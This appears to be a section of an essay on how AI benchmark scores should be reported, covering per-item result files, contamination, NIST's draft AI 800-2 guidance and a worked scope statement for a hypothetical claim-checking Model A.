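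A file of per-claim results also improves comparisons between models. Readers can't tell from A's 83% and B's 79.5% how often the two fail on the same claims. Assuming their mistakes are unrelated, A's lead of 3.5 points has a margin of error of 3.4. If, according to the file, both are right on 720 claims, only A on 110 and only B on 75, the margin shrinks to 2.7.

Jiang and colleagues used such files to group 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animals are afraid of which others, based on which models got them right. The groups largely matched the correct answers, such as "wolf" or "mouse", so part of a model's score seems to reflect which animals it tends to name. A total score could not have shown this. They also looked for questions on which otherwise strong models do worse than weak ones, a pattern that may indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. MMLU-Pro, a harder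 successor to MMLU, had fewer such questions than the original, but some remained despite expert review.

Their analysis of MMLU-Pro also raises a problem for tables that report scores by subject. The four patterns that best explained differences among 72 models looked like kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, and questions within one subject could differ a good deal. This interpretation is loose, because a language model suggested names for the patterns and the researchers then revised them. If it is right, a user who reweights scores by subject could be grouping the questions the wrong way, and would need results for individual questions to choose better groups.

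The main objection is contamination. In 2023, Alon Jacovi and colleagues called for an end to uploading test data in plain text, and proposed encryption and restricted access to keep the questions out of training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who own the data and everyone else, and that published items help researchers to detect contamination. Both concerns are reasonable, but reweighting needs only each item's date, source, topic and mark, not its text. As a compromise, evaluators could publish those columns at once and release the text after a newer test has replaced the old one. Until then, outsiders couldn't look for faulty questions or define strata that depend on the wording.

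Jiang and colleagues have started a public repository, OpenEval, with over 225,000 items from 64 datasets and more than 8 million responses. The data come from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which were already public but awkward to combine. A repository can include the dates and sources of its items only if the compilers recorded them.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide that the institute published on 30 January 2026 and opened for comment until 31 March. The guide covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and the practices are voluntary.

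NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators document whether a benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy for it, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid stretching results beyond their intended scope (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also advises them to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

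The Princeton researchers agree that claims should be qualified but want more qualifications. They tested 14 leading models from early 2024 to late 2025 in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability, which includes giving the same result on repeated runs, improved only slightly. They recommend against presenting a single run as proof that a model can do a task reliably. They also want claims to state whether a person will check the model's work, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone.

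The first best-practice document from an international network of public institutes, NAAIMES (2026), says that the interpretation of results is outside its scope. The institutes are in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document.

### A scope statement for Model A

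Model A's evaluators could publish the following. It uses the mix of topics by year that would explain A's falling yearly scores, and it assumes that, in every journal, the papers support half of the claims.

In one run in November 2026, Model A judged 830 of 1,000 claims correctly (83%). All the claims come from papers that appeared before A's training cutoff of June 2025, so its training data may include those papers.

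| Topic | Journals | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | 6 | 180 | 150 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 600 |
| Physics | 3 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| Social science | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

| Topic | Score | 95% interval for these journals | Evidence about other journals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | 90% | 88% to 92% | All six journals scored 90% |
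| Physics | 80% | 75% to 85% | All three journals scored 80% |
| Social science | 50% | 40% to 60% | None, because the test has only one |
| All claims | 83% | 81% to 85% | 74% to 92% for ten other journals |

The result supports these uses:

- An editor can use A to check claims from 2017 to 2021 in the nine biomedical and physics journals, and should expect about one verdict in ten to be wrong in biomedicine and one in five in physics.
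- On claims like those in the test, a buyer can choose A over Model B if biomedical claims outnumber social-science claims by more than 2.5 to 1.

It does not support these:

- Checking social-science claims from any other journal.
- Checking papers published after 2021. A's yearly scores in biomedicine are level, but 600 claims are too few to rule out a decline of 1.8 points a year, which would leave A at about 76% on biomedical papers from 2026.
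- Checking claims in law, chemistry or any other topic that the test leaves out, where A's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.
- Checking a stream in which far more or far fewer than half of the claims are supported. In physics, A is right about 95% of supported claims and 65% of unsupported ones.
- Letting A decide without an editor, because the test counts mistakes but doesn't measure the harm they do.

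The result needs another check by 1 December 2027, or sooner if the developer replaces this version of the model. Anyone planning to use A on papers published after 2021 should first test it on recent ones. About 140 new biomedical claims would be enough to measure its accuracy on those papers to within 5 points.

The deadline is a judgement, because no formula gives the date when a score stops being valid. The claims from 2017 to 2021 will hardly change, apart from corrections to the papers, so the main risk for them is a change in the model. New papers need a check before the first use and regular checks afterwards, because the error in predicting one year's score from another's tends to grow with the number of years between them.

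By contrast, the statement "Model A verifies scientific claims with 83% accuracy" gives every reader the same number, whatever they want to check.

| Reader | Figure in the short sentence | Figure from the scope statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics journal checking its 2017–2021 issues, if it is one of the three in the test | 83% | 80%, give or take 5 points |
| Fact-checking desk with physics claims, a fifth of them supported | 83% | 71% |
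| Publisher with 60% social science and 20% each of the other topics | 83% | 64%, if its journals resemble the one in the test |
| Biomedical journal checking papers from 2026 | 83% | None until somebody tests recent papers |
| Law publisher | 83% | None |

The full statement is too long for an abstract or a press release, but one sentence can convey much of it: "In one run, Model A correctly judged 83% of 1,000 claims from papers published in ten journals between 2017 and 2021: 90% in biomedicine, 80% in physics and 50% in the single social-science journal." Journalists could still report only the 83%, but they would know they were leaving out the 50%. The benchmark's compilers can also save later evaluators work by including a script that produces both tables from a model's verdicts.

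Even the full statement would mislead the publisher whose social-science claims are mostly about interview studies, because the compilers never labelled studies by method. If the evaluators also publish each claim with A's mark on it, the publisher can sort the 100 social-science claims by method and reweight the scores to match its own mix of methods.
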